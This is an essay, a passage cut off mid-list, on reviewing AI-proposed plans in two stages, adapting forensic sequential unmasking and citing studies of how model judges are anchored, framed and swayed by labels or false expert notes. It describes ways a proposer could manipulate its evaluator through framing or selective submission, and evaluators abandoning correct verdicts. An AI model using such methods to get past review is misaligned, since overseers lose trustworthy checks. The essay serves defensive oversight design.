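# Reviewing AI-proposed plans in two stages: judging the plan before reading its justification

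## The forensic procedure and what it becomes in plan review

Two-stage plan review is a method for judging plans that AI systems write. An AI system, the proposer, writes a plan and a justification, which contains its stated reasons and claims of confidence. The evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, first sees only the plan, which consists of the proposed actions with their order, resources and conditions. The evaluator records a first assessment, a verdict with probabilities and reasons, before reading the justification. The evaluator may then change the assessment, but must write down what caused the change and what evidence supports it. The method copies sequential unmasking, a forensic practice in which examiners study and document crime scene evidence before they see the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile.

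In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes to move a hospital's appointment database to new servers on a Saturday night and shut down the old servers on Sunday. If the move fails, the hospital has no way to revert. The system's justification says that running two live databases would risk double bookings, that it has rehearsed the move, and that it estimates a 98 percent chance of success. An evaluator can read this justification before or after the plan. The text is the same either way, so the two-stage method is worth the effort only if the reading order changes the evaluator's verdict.

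### One system proposes, others evaluate, people choose

This kind of review assumes that the system that writes a plan does not also approve it. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this arrangement an open agency. He contrasts it with the single powerful agent described in much AI safety writing, which plans and acts by itself and whose plans may stay hidden. In an open agency, generative models produce many different proposals on request, most of which go unused. Separate critics help compare the proposals, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets. In Drexler's follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), humans choose the plan with the help of evaluations and explanations from AI systems.

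Drexler is describing roles, though, and the same language model might write the hospital plan under one prompt and criticize it under another. Separate roles therefore do not guarantee independent judgments, especially if the critic starts from the proposer's argument for the plan.

Drexler also remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. He is talking about descriptions of what a plan does, which have to be clear enough for other systems to act on, so his remark doesn't count against withholding the justification. The hospital plan can fully describe every step of the migration without including reasons to approve it.

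### How a justification can change the reading of a plan

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) uses three shapes in a row to show that what people see first can determine how they interpret what comes next. The middle shape, which can be read as a B or a 13, sits between an A on the left and a 14 on the right. People who start from the left read it as a B, while those who start from the right often read it as a 13.

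Something similar happens with arguments. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) reviews two experiments by Carlson and Russo, one with students and one with people selected for jury duty. Participants tended to favor a verdict before they had heard all the evidence, and then interpreted new evidence as support for whichever verdict they favored at the time. Another study in the review found that prior bias influenced jurors when the evidence was ambiguous, but not when it favored the prosecution.

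What a reader already knows can also change how they interpret a step in a plan. A reader who has just learned about double bookings sees the instruction to shut down the old servers on Sunday as a precaution, while a reader without that context sees a hospital giving up its only fallback within a day of a risky move, even though both have read the instruction correctly. These experiments studied people, and whether language models err in the same way needs separate evidence.

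### The Mayfield fingerprint

In one forensic case, investigators could watch this happen feature by feature. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its databases for similar prints and found 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, an attorney in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, a unit chief concurred, and a court-appointed expert later agreed. All four were wrong. Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released after 14 days in custody.

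The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published a review of the error in 2006. By then it knew whose finger had made the print, so it could check whether the examiner had read it correctly. Before seeing any candidate, the examiner had marked seven points where a ridge ends or splits in two, for use in the database search. After seeing Mayfield's print, he reinterpreted five of them, and each change brought his reading of the crime-scene print closer to Mayfield's. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and moved one point down a ridge. His original reading had been right on four of the five.

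He also began to find new features. Five of the points he charted had no counterpart in Daoud's print and were blurred or ambiguous at best in the print from the bag. These five raised the number of apparent matches from 10 to 15. The office called this circular reasoning because the examiner had used the suspect's print to decide what the evidence showed, then counted the result as agreement between the two.

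No FBI rule required him to record what he saw before the comparison. The seven points were recorded only because the database search needed them. He told investigators that his practice was to ignore his earlier marking during comparison and look at the print afresh, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. The office warned that without a record made before the comparison, an examiner may lose track of which features came from the evidence and which from the suspect.

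A written first analysis would have exposed the five reversals, but it would not have removed every cause of the error. Ten of the similarities were real, an extremely unusual coincidence between two people's fingers. The Office of the Inspector General also faulted the examiners for relying on tiny details such as pores and for accepting weak explanations where the prints differed. It recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anything. Its follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), found that the FBI Laboratory now required this, at least partly in response to the Mayfield findings.

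### Sequential unmasking, step by step

DNA analysts face a version of the same problem. A crime-scene sample may mix the DNA of several people, or hold too little of it, and the analyst has to decide which signals are real. Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* that followed a two-day meeting in Washington, proposed a fixed order of work:

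1. A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what to test and keeps information that the task does not require away from the analyst.
2. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample by itself. This means determining its alleles (the genetic variants that the test detects), judging how many people contributed, and estimating how likely it is that the test missed something.
3. The analyst documents that interpretation and lists which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
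4. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and revises the list for the remaining, unknown contributor.
5. The laboratory calculates how common the people are who would fit that list.
6. Only now does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check them against the list.

The analyst records in writing what would count as a match, and how much a match would mean, before seeing a suspect's profile. Krane and colleagues did not want to keep analysts ignorant of useful facts. For instance, the material on which a stain was found may determine how to extract the DNA, and they left such decisions to the case manager. They also worried that case managers would let information slip to analysts, so they suggested a firewall between the two.

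Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with the proposal in principle but pointed out that nobody knew how often such bias occurred, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, judged the studies behind the proposal inconclusive and warned that a fix for a poorly understood problem might do more harm than the problem. Krane and colleagues replied that the procedure added almost no burden and that waiting was the greater risk. That reply is weaker for plan review, where somebody has to split every submission in two and the evaluator has to judge twice. Wells's objection still applies, because a team that stages its reviews without measuring the results will not know whether staging helped.

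The 2008 procedure let analysts change anything after the reveal, provided that they documented the change. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015), which shares some authors with the 2008 procedure, observed that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but does not prevent it. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, therefore limits later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners rate their confidence in each judgment before the reveal. They could then easily revise a tentative judgment, while a change to a confident one would either trigger a blind review by a second examiner or be forbidden. Dror has since extended the approach to the order in which examiners see all case information, starting with the most objective and least biasing material.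 Plan review needs its own limits on changes, because a justification can bring in new facts.

The National Commission on Forensic Science reports in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that the Netherlands' national forensic institute has successfully adopted these ideas for DNA, and that the FBI, Virginia and Minnesota laboratories use similar procedures for fingerprints.

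### The same parts in plan review

Each element of the forensic procedure has a counterpart when the evidence is a plan. In the table, the stage-one text is everything the evaluator may read before recording a first assessment. Committing an assessment means recording it so that nobody can later change it without leaving a trace.

| Forensic element | Counterpart in plan review | Hospital example |
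|---|---|---|
| Trace evidence | The plan, as it appears in the stage-one text | Move on Saturday night, shutdown on Sunday, no way back |
| Reference sample | The justification | Double bookings, the rehearsal, 98 percent confidence |
| Case manager | A person or program that holds both parts and releases the justification only after the evaluator commits the first assessment | A member of the IT staff who has no say in the verdict |
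| Documented change | A documented revision of the first assessment | "Raised chance of success from 60 to 75 percent; the rehearsal log shows a complete run" |

### Where the analogy weakens

Unlike a fingerprint, a plan has an author who may want a particular verdict. The proposer can slip its reasons into the plan, which the evaluator reads first. If the plan reads "retire the redundant old servers", the evaluator has already absorbed an argument, because whether the servers are redundant is what is in dispute. Forensic examiners face a mild form of this problem. Dror and colleagues mention handwriting and voice samples, in which the meaning of the words can bias the person who analyzes their form. But the writer of a ransom note is rarely trying to influence a handwriting expert, whereas a proposer may have learned during training what wins approval.

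The proposer also decides which plan to submit. The Office of the Inspector General noted that searching a very large fingerprint database will turn up the closest non-matches along with any true match, and that examiners should take particular care with such candidates. If a proposer drafts a hundred plans and submits the one most likely to please, the evaluator could similarly face a bad plan that closely resembles a good one, and withholding the justification doesn't reduce that risk.

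A justification can also contain facts the evaluator needs. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a security hole in the hospital's old servers. That would be a real reason to shut them down on Sunday, and an evaluator who did not know it would mark the plan down unfairly. Under the National Commission on Forensic Science's test, information is relevant to an examiner's task if it bears on how probable the physical evidence is under each of the competing hypotheses. The surface that a fingerprint came from is relevant because a curved surface can distort a print. A suspect's confession is not, because it makes guilt more likely without changing what the print would look like if the suspect, or someone else, had left it. The security hole is like the curved surface, since it changes what the Sunday shutdown means, while the 98 percent is like the confession. Real justifications mix both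 kinds of information, often within a sentence, so withholding the whole justification also withholds the useful part.

The investigators in the Mayfield review could also tell that four of the five changes were mistakes, because they could check them against Daoud's print. By contrast, a plan that the hospital rejects never runs, and one that runs and fails may still have been a reasonable bet. So when an evaluator moves from "reject" to "approve" after reading the justification, the change alone does not show whether the evaluator learned something or gave in.

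### Why order would not matter to an ideal reasoner

Someone who weighed all evidence correctly would reach the same verdict in either order. Write G for "the plan is good", x for the plan and j for the justification. Bayes' rule gives the odds on G after reading the plan and then the justification:

odds(G | x, j) = odds(G) × P(x | G) / P(x | not G) × P(j | x, G) / P(j | x, not G)

The two fractions multiply to P(x, j | G) / P(x, j | not G), in which the order of x and j makes no difference. In an invented example, the evaluator starts at even odds that the plan is good. The plan has no way back, a feature four times as common among bad plans as among good ones, so reading it moves the odds to 1:4. Among such plans, this justification is twice as likely to accompany a good one as a bad one, which brings the odds to 1:2, a probability of one third. In the reverse order, the justification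 alone moves the odds to 5:4, and the plan, correctly weighed in light of the justification, multiplies them by 2/5, which again gives 1:2.

An ideal reasoner would also account for the proposer's skill. If the proposer could write an equally convincing justification for a bad plan of the same kind, the last fraction in the formula equals one, and the justification should not change the evaluator's judgment.

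If the justification changes how the evaluator weighs the plan, the evaluator counts it twice, once directly and once through its effect on their judgment of the plan. Suppose that, after reading about double bookings, the evaluator treats the missing fallback as minor and multiplies the odds by 4/5 instead of 2/5. The odds end at 1:1, and the plan's probability is one half when it should have been one third.

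The person who chooses a plan can also count the same evidence twice. Curley and colleagues describe what forensic scholars call the criminalist paradox. A forensic scientist who knows about a confession may judge the physical evidence more accurately as a result, but the jury then hears about the confession both directly and, without realizing it, through the scientist's conclusion. In an open agency, the chooser may read both the evaluator's assessment and the proposer's justification. If the evaluator had the justification from the start, the chooser cannot tell how much of the assessment merely repeats it. A first assessment made before the evaluator sees the justification avoids this problem.

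Staging therefore helps only when someone in the chain departs from the ideal in a way that a change of order can correct. An evaluator who doesn't know why a migration needs a fallback will overlook a missing one whichever document comes first. An evaluator who stubbornly sticks to a first verdict will do worse under staging, because the procedure has them reach a verdict before they have all the facts.

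## Dividing a submission into stages

Whether an evaluator can judge a plan fairly before reading its justification depends on what else stage one includes. The simplest division puts only the plan in stage one. In the hospital case, that would hide the rules the migration has to obey as well as the proposer's 98 percent figure.

A submission usually contains more than a plan and a justification. The hospital sets a task and some constraints. The proposer lists steps, cites facts, makes forecasts, gives reasons and states its confidence. The file may also show which model wrote the plan and what an earlier reviewer thought of it. Someone has to decide whether the evaluator sees each part before the first assessment, after it, or never.

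### Three criteria and a worksheet

Forensic laboratories make the same decision about case files. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) proposed three criteria for it. Biasing power is how strongly information pushes the examiner toward one conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the reader's beliefs. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. The examiner starts with the evidence itself, then moves on to the other information, taking the less biasing, more objective and more relevant items first. In Dror's example, a detective should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony.

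*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the criteria into a worksheet, mainly for case managers and intake staff. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and notes how to limit any harm the information could do. The three scales in effect measure biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, so low ratings are better. Information with high ratings is revealed late or not at all.

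Quigley-McBride and colleagues also suggest ratings for common kinds of forensic information, based on published experiments. A suspect's sample gets 4 for biasing power, 4 for subjectivity and 1 for irrelevance. Knowing which side hired the examiner gets 4, 1 and 5. Adding the three ratings would be a mistake, because the totals are nearly equal, at 9 and 10, even though the examiner needs the suspect's sample to make a comparison and never needs to know which side hired them.

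The article gives no rule for combining the ratings. It allows laboratories to set cut-offs above which information never reaches the examiner, but does not specify their values because cases differ so much. For plan review, a workable rule is to use relevance to decide whether the reviewer sees an item, biasing power to decide when, and objectivity to break ties.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues report no trial of whether the worksheet reduces errors. *Bias is persistent*, a preregistered experiment on criminal risk assessment with 308 lay participants, found that sequencing the case information did not protect against contextual bias. Moving an irrelevant item to the back of the file may therefore not be enough, and it should be left out if possible.

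### Rating the hospital's submission

The table applies the worksheet to the hospital case, with a few invented details added. The ratings are illustrative.

| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: move the appointment database to new servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stage one |
| Constraints: lose no appointments; reopen booking by 7 a.m. on Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stage one |
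| Cited fact: the old servers lose power on Sunday | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stage one |
| Steps: move on Saturday night, with five hours allotted; shut down on Sunday; no way back | 2 | 2 | 1 | Stage one |
| Rehearsal log | 3 | 2 | 2 | After the first assessment |
| Forecast: the move will take under four hours | 3 | 3 | 2 | After the first assessment |
| Reasons: two live databases would risk double bookings | 4 | 4 | 2 | After the first assessment |
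| Stated confidence: 98 percent | 5 | 3 | 4 | After the reasons |
| Earlier review: "approved" | 4 | 3 | 5 | Last |
| Proposer's identity | 4 | 3 | 5 | Last, or never |

The earlier review has the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for another examiner's decision about the same evidence. They give that decision a 5 for irrelevance. Although a competent colleague's opinion can be informative, the second examiner's job is to provide an independent check, and the first examiner's answer contributes nothing to that.

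The steps get a 2 for biasing power because a proposer can word them persuasively, so the plan should be rewritten before the evaluator reads it.

Two raters would probably differ by a point on some items, but that matters little unless it changes which items go in stage one. The ratings alone don't determine where stage one should end. It should include enough for the evaluator to know what the plan had to achieve, but end before the proposer's argument, so that the evaluator makes a first assessment without having read it.

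### What a language model gets wrong without the facts

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much worse an evaluator performs when it is given too little information. Language models looked for errors in text from seven public datasets, which included news summaries, answers to questions and responses to detailed instructions. Each model worked under two conditions. In one, it received the output along with the material that the output had to be consistent with, such as the source article or the instruction. In the other, it received the output without that material. The model, the rest of the prompt and the scoring stayed the same.

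In one case, a user asked how much it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The evaluator read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it could see the passages, the evaluator pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

Using a stronger evaluator did not make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues compared three models, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 factual claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that an evaluator flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

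Besides missing errors, an evaluator can object to things that are correct. When the evaluator checked news summaries without the articles, it caught 93 percent of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80 percent of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged only 31 percent of the correct ones. An evaluator who isn't given the hospital's constraints may likewise seem thorough while producing a long list of mostly wrong objections.

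Wrong objections do damage if somebody acts on them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions containing constraints that a program could check, such as a required length or keyword. The models that had written the responses were told to revise them, with or without an evaluator's report. The responses met 84 percent of the constraints before revision. After revision, they met 87 percent without a report, 88 percent with a report from an evaluator that had read the instruction, and 70 percent with a report from an evaluator that had seen only the response. The reports from evaluators that hadn't read the instruction led the models to fix 90 violations and introduce 331 new ones.

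A follow-up on 300 of the responses more closely resembles a badly divided plan submission. Kumar and colleagues showed the evaluator the user's general request with the specific constraints removed. Revisions based on the evaluator's reports broke 66 constraints and fixed 28, and the share of constraints met fell by 8 percentage points. The equivalent in the hospital case would be telling the evaluator that the database has to move, but not that booking must reopen by 7 a.m. on Monday.

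Showing an evaluator the task without the facts can even be worse than showing it neither. On one set of questions, an evaluator that saw only the answers flagged 20 percent of the correct ones. When it also saw the questions, but no source material, it flagged 54 percent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the evaluator to form its own answer and then mark down anything different, although the two prompts were also worded differently. An evaluator who knows only that a hospital wants to move a database might similarly imagine a standard migration and object wherever the plan departs from it.

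None of these datasets contains plans for future action, so the effects may differ in size for plans. Reading the problem also did not always make an evaluator useful. When the task was to correct arithmetic, reports from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the solutions slightly worse on average, while those from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 improved them. Only 32 of the 81 advance predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the standard they had set. But the gap between informed and uninformed evaluators held up across models and datasets, and the reason for it applies to plans too. If a plan is acceptable under one set of constraints and unacceptable under another, nobody can judge it without knowing which set applies.

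### The minimum for stage one

Stage one should therefore contain everything that any plan for the same task would have to respect: the task, all the constraints, and the facts about the hospital's systems and schedule that limit what is possible. It also has to contain the plan's steps in full, with their order, resources and conditions. Material that only supports this particular plan can be left for stage two.

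Forensic science also has a dispute about withholding too much information. *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) discusses the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the widely seen video of the restraint before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an investigation of a sudden death in custody has to start with the circumstances, and that no investigator should set them aside at any point. The video would surely influence anyone who watched it, but it also shows what happened to the body that the pathologist is examining. If an evaluator cannot do the job without an item, it belongs in stage one even if it is highly biasing.

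When Kumar and colleagues buried the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the evaluator found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The evaluator raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when given a source that belonged to a different item, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. These results suggest that a case manager who is unsure whether a page of the hospital's server documentation matters can include it with little loss in error detection, but that another hospital's migration policy is no substitute for this hospital's own.

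Adding an example of a good migration plan for comparison would probably do more harm than good, because a database migration can succeed in many ways. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that placing a correct reference summary next to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the evaluator flagged accurate sentences that the reference did not cover. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

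### Facts that appear only in the justification

Suppose the hospital's proposer ends its justification with this sentence: "The old servers lose power on Sunday anyway, so there is no point in planning a way back." Neither the task description nor the plan mentions the power loss. If the whole justification stays sealed, the evaluator will probably reject the plan and recommend keeping the old servers running for another two weeks, which is impossible.

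The sentence contains a fact and a conclusion, and the two need different treatment. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest a similar split for fingerprint database searches, which return candidates ranked by similarity. The examiner needs the candidates, but the ranking can bias their judgment. A second analyst would therefore run the search and shuffle the results. The examiner would analyze the shuffled candidates before seeing the ranking, and would have to document and justify any change of mind.

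For the hospital, the case manager can divide the work as follows:

1. Read the justification and list every factual claim that any plan for this task would have to take into account.
2. Check each claim with a source other than the proposer. Here, that means asking the hospital's facilities department about the power.
3. Add the confirmed facts to the stage-one text in neutral words, with their source: "Facilities will cut power to the old server room at 6 p.m. on Sunday."
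4. Leave the conclusion in the justification.

The old servers must go off because of the power cut, but the hospital could still copy the old database to other machines as a fallback, or move a week earlier. An evaluator who knows about the power cut can raise these options, but may never look for them after also reading that there is "no point" in a way back.

If nobody can confirm a fact in time, the case manager can mark it as unconfirmed and ask for two assessments, one that assumes the power goes off and one that assumes it stays on. This takes more work, but the evaluator does not have to trust the proposer or ignore a fact that may be decisive.

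Moving facts from the justification into stage one lets the proposer influence that stage, because it chooses which facts to mention. Its statements could all be true and still favor the plan, so a case manager who takes facts only from the justification will write a stage-one text that leans toward approval. To correct for this, the case manager can ask hospital staff a question that doesn't depend on the plan, such as what else is happening to these servers and clinics over the weekend. Staff might reply that the database vendor's support line is closed on Sundays, which the proposer had no reason to mention.

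The rehearsal log is harder to place. It is fairly objective and clearly relevant, so it could arguably go in stage one. But the proposer ran the rehearsal and may have reported the best of several attempts, and the log is evidence for this plan rather than a condition every plan has to meet. If the evaluator first estimates the chance of success without the log, the later change in that estimate shows how much the log contributed. The forecast that the move will take under four hours can wait until stage two for the same reason. The five hours allotted in the timetable belong in stage one because they are part of the plan, and the evaluator should judge whether they are enough.

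The claim that two databases would cause double bookings belongs with the proposer's reasons, even though it sounds like a fact about databases. It assumes that both databases would accept new appointments, but the hospital could keep the old one as a read-only copy.

### Why earlier verdicts come last

An earlier reviewer's "approved" is short and easy to leave in a file by accident. It can cause anchoring, in which information seen earlier pulls a later judgment toward it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* with eight language models that graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another version added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below the passing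 mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The note had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one text, the drop was about the same whether the previous score was 1 or 3.9. The note also contained an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect.

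Kapetanovic and colleagues also studied messages that a company had to check for prohibited content. They had GPT-4.1 rejudge 222 messages that an older classifier had labeled wrongly. It corrected 22 percent of the labels when the prompt left out the classifier's answer and 11 percent when the prompt included it. An earlier verdict is therefore especially harmful when it is wrong, which is when a second review matters most. Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts prevented a loss of accuracy in another part of the message data, but did not reduce the effect on grades in the one case where they tried it. Their most direct advice is to leave such information out of the prompt.

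These models could only read what they were given. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators that can check the facts for themselves resist a false verdict. Four language models received the full record of an AI agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each model judged whether the agent had succeeded, first without a hint and then with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

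One of their cases resembles the hospital's. An agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The evaluator queried the database, found all 200 records, and passed the work. When the false note was in its prompt, the same model ran the same kinds of checks and again found that the migration had succeeded. But it marked the work as failed, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

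Every evaluator reversed some of its correct verdicts on each of the five datasets. The share reversed ranged from 3 to 77 percent, depending on the evaluator and dataset. When the note always pointed to the wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 76 to 47 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 75 to 67 percent. In most of these two models' harmful reversals, as in the migration case, the evaluator found the right answer and then gave it up, so tools that help an evaluator find the facts don't make it rely on them over an expert's opinion. Both models also reversed themselves more often in cases they had investigated longer.

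False notes are a harsh test, and real reviewers are often right. Brown and colleagues found that a note contradicting an evaluator's wrong verdict sometimes led the evaluator to correct it, and that about a third of these corrections came from a better investigation. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30 to 12 percent. These helpful reversals are a reason to release earlier reviews eventually instead of destroying them. The results from Brown and colleagues and from Kapetanovic and colleagues support keeping earlier verdicts out of stage one. Neither group tested showing an evaluator the earlier verdict after it had committed to its own, so the results do not show that a late release is safe.

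An earlier review may still contain something the evaluator needs at the start. If the reviewer noticed that the new servers have too little disk space, the case manager can confirm this fact about the hospital's systems and add it to stage one, as with the power cut. If the reviewer only suspected a problem, "Check whether the new servers have enough disk space" is safer than "the reviewer found too little disk space", although even a request steers the evaluator's attention. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues compared notes asserting that the agent's work contained certain types of error with notes asking the evaluator to check for them. The assertions led the model to mark 46 to 65 percent of the error types it had previously left unmarked, while the requests led it to mark 22 to 24 percent.

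## Removing framing from the plan and testing what still leaks

A proposer can write reasons into the plan itself, for example by naming a step "urgent rescue of failing servers", and sealing the justification does not remove them. Such wording is framing because it can change the evaluator's judgment without changing the facts. It is also leakage when it lets the evaluator infer what the sealed justification contains.

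### How an argument gets into a plan

The name "urgent rescue of failing servers" presupposes that the servers are failing. A reader who accepts this may ask whether the rescue is fast enough but not whether the servers need rescuing. Language models can make the same mistake. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, attributes the mistake to reasoning from a false presupposition in the question, rather than to social pressure.

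A single verb, such as "retire" instead of "shut down", can have a similar effect. Omissions matter too, because a reader who sees only the Saturday move compares it with doing nothing. The move looks hastier if the text mentions that the hospital could keep a read-only copy of the old database on another machine.

Tone and length also affect model judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 12 biases in language models that judge answers, including reactions to length, order, tone and fake citations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated nine of the tests on newer models. In some of them, the judge compared a better and a worse answer, then compared them again after another model had padded one or rewritten it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. On questions with a definite answer, five 2026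 models picked the better answer 94 to 98 percent of the time before these changes and 77 to 84 percent afterwards.

The emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop. A proposer is also more likely to sound confident than angry. All five models penalized padding even though their instructions told them to ignore length, so a proposer that writes at length may hurt its own plan. Swapping the two answers hardly mattered to these models, but that doesn't show how they react to order within a plan, where the lack of a fallback may come up only after two paragraphs of benefits.

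The table shows invented text from the hospital's proposer beside a neutral rewrite.

| Kind of framing | Proposer's text | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in a step name | "Step 1: Urgent rescue of failing servers" | "Step 1: Copy the appointment database to the new servers on Saturday night. Time allotted: five hours." |
| Loaded verb | "Step 2: Retire the obsolete servers" | "Step 2: Shut down the old servers on Sunday." |
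| Assertive tone | "Booking will unquestionably be back well before Monday" | Removed; the forecast waits for stage two |
| Order and length | Two paragraphs on faster booking, then "rollback not required" | "If the move fails: no way back to the old servers." This line follows step 2 directly. |
| Omitted alternatives | "The migration path is as follows" | "Alternatives considered: none listed." |
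| Date and source label | "2026 best-practice edition, prepared by an expert migration system" | Removed |

If "failing" is true, the case manager can add a confirmed fact, as with the power cut, such as "Two disks in the old servers reported errors in November."

A rewrite can also tilt the text against the plan. A rewriter who wants to seem rigorous may change "shut down the old servers on Sunday" to "irreversibly destroy the hospital's only fallback", though both refer to the same action.

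### Labels that move verdicts but rarely appear in explanations

Dates and source labels are easy to study because an experimenter can change them without changing the text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked them to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. The prompt labeled one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. A second run swapped the labels.

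On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it carried the 2025 label and 42 percent when it carried the 1950 label. Gemini's share fell from 58 to 42 percent. Source labels had an effect too. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when the prompt attributed it to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44 percent when the labels were swapped. None of the explanations in the study mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

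Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six models and six kinds of labels. Labels for date, source, age and education often changed the models' choices, while labels for the author's gender and ethnicity made little difference. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when that story had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. Labeling the author as educated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points, and 13 percent of the model's explanations mentioned education.

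Even explanations that mention a label are a poor guide to its influence. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its explanations, and its choices still shifted 32 points toward the newer answer. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent, but those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

An evaluator's own account therefore cannot show that framing left its verdict unaffected. An evaluator that has read a label can give a plausible reason for its verdict, which may even be a good one, but it has no record of what it would have decided without the label. The researchers could see the effect only because they ran both versions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may not help either, since it did not reduce the effect of earlier scores when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it.

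Most of these judges are old now, but labels also affect newer ones. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, which suggested an author such as "Sergey", "Chen" or "Claude", and repeated each combination 152 times. The effects were typically small, 0.1 to 0.2 points, but varied between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, but it scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower.

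Labels matter especially if the same model both writes and evaluates plans. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. All ten models rated sets higher when they were labeled as the judge's own, by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true.

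However, labels do not change models' judgments on every task. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three language models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained fallacies. On a five-point scale, people gave the fallacious comments 3.35 when told that a human had written them and 2.40 when told nothing about the author. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, perhaps because a fallacy is something definite to find. In plan review, labels are probably more dangerous for loose questions, such as whether the hospital should accept the risk, than for definite ones, such as whether five hours is enough to copy the database.

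### Three remedies and their faults

Removing framing from the text is safer than telling the evaluator to ignore it. Such an instruction is easy to add but unreliable, as shown by the models that penalized padding despite their instructions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on three older models. The instructions made the models' choices depend much less on the position of the options, but slightly lowered accuracy on problems involving anchoring and sunk costs.

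**Deleting metadata.** A program can strip file names, document dates, version numbers and author names from submissions. Popov suggests scrambling metadata for this purpose. The program should treat all submissions the same way, because documents without a label often scored lower in his tests than labeled ones. It also has to distinguish the document's date from dates in the plan, since "Saturday night" is part of what the evaluator must judge. Deleting metadata does not remove framing in the text itself, such as "urgent rescue".

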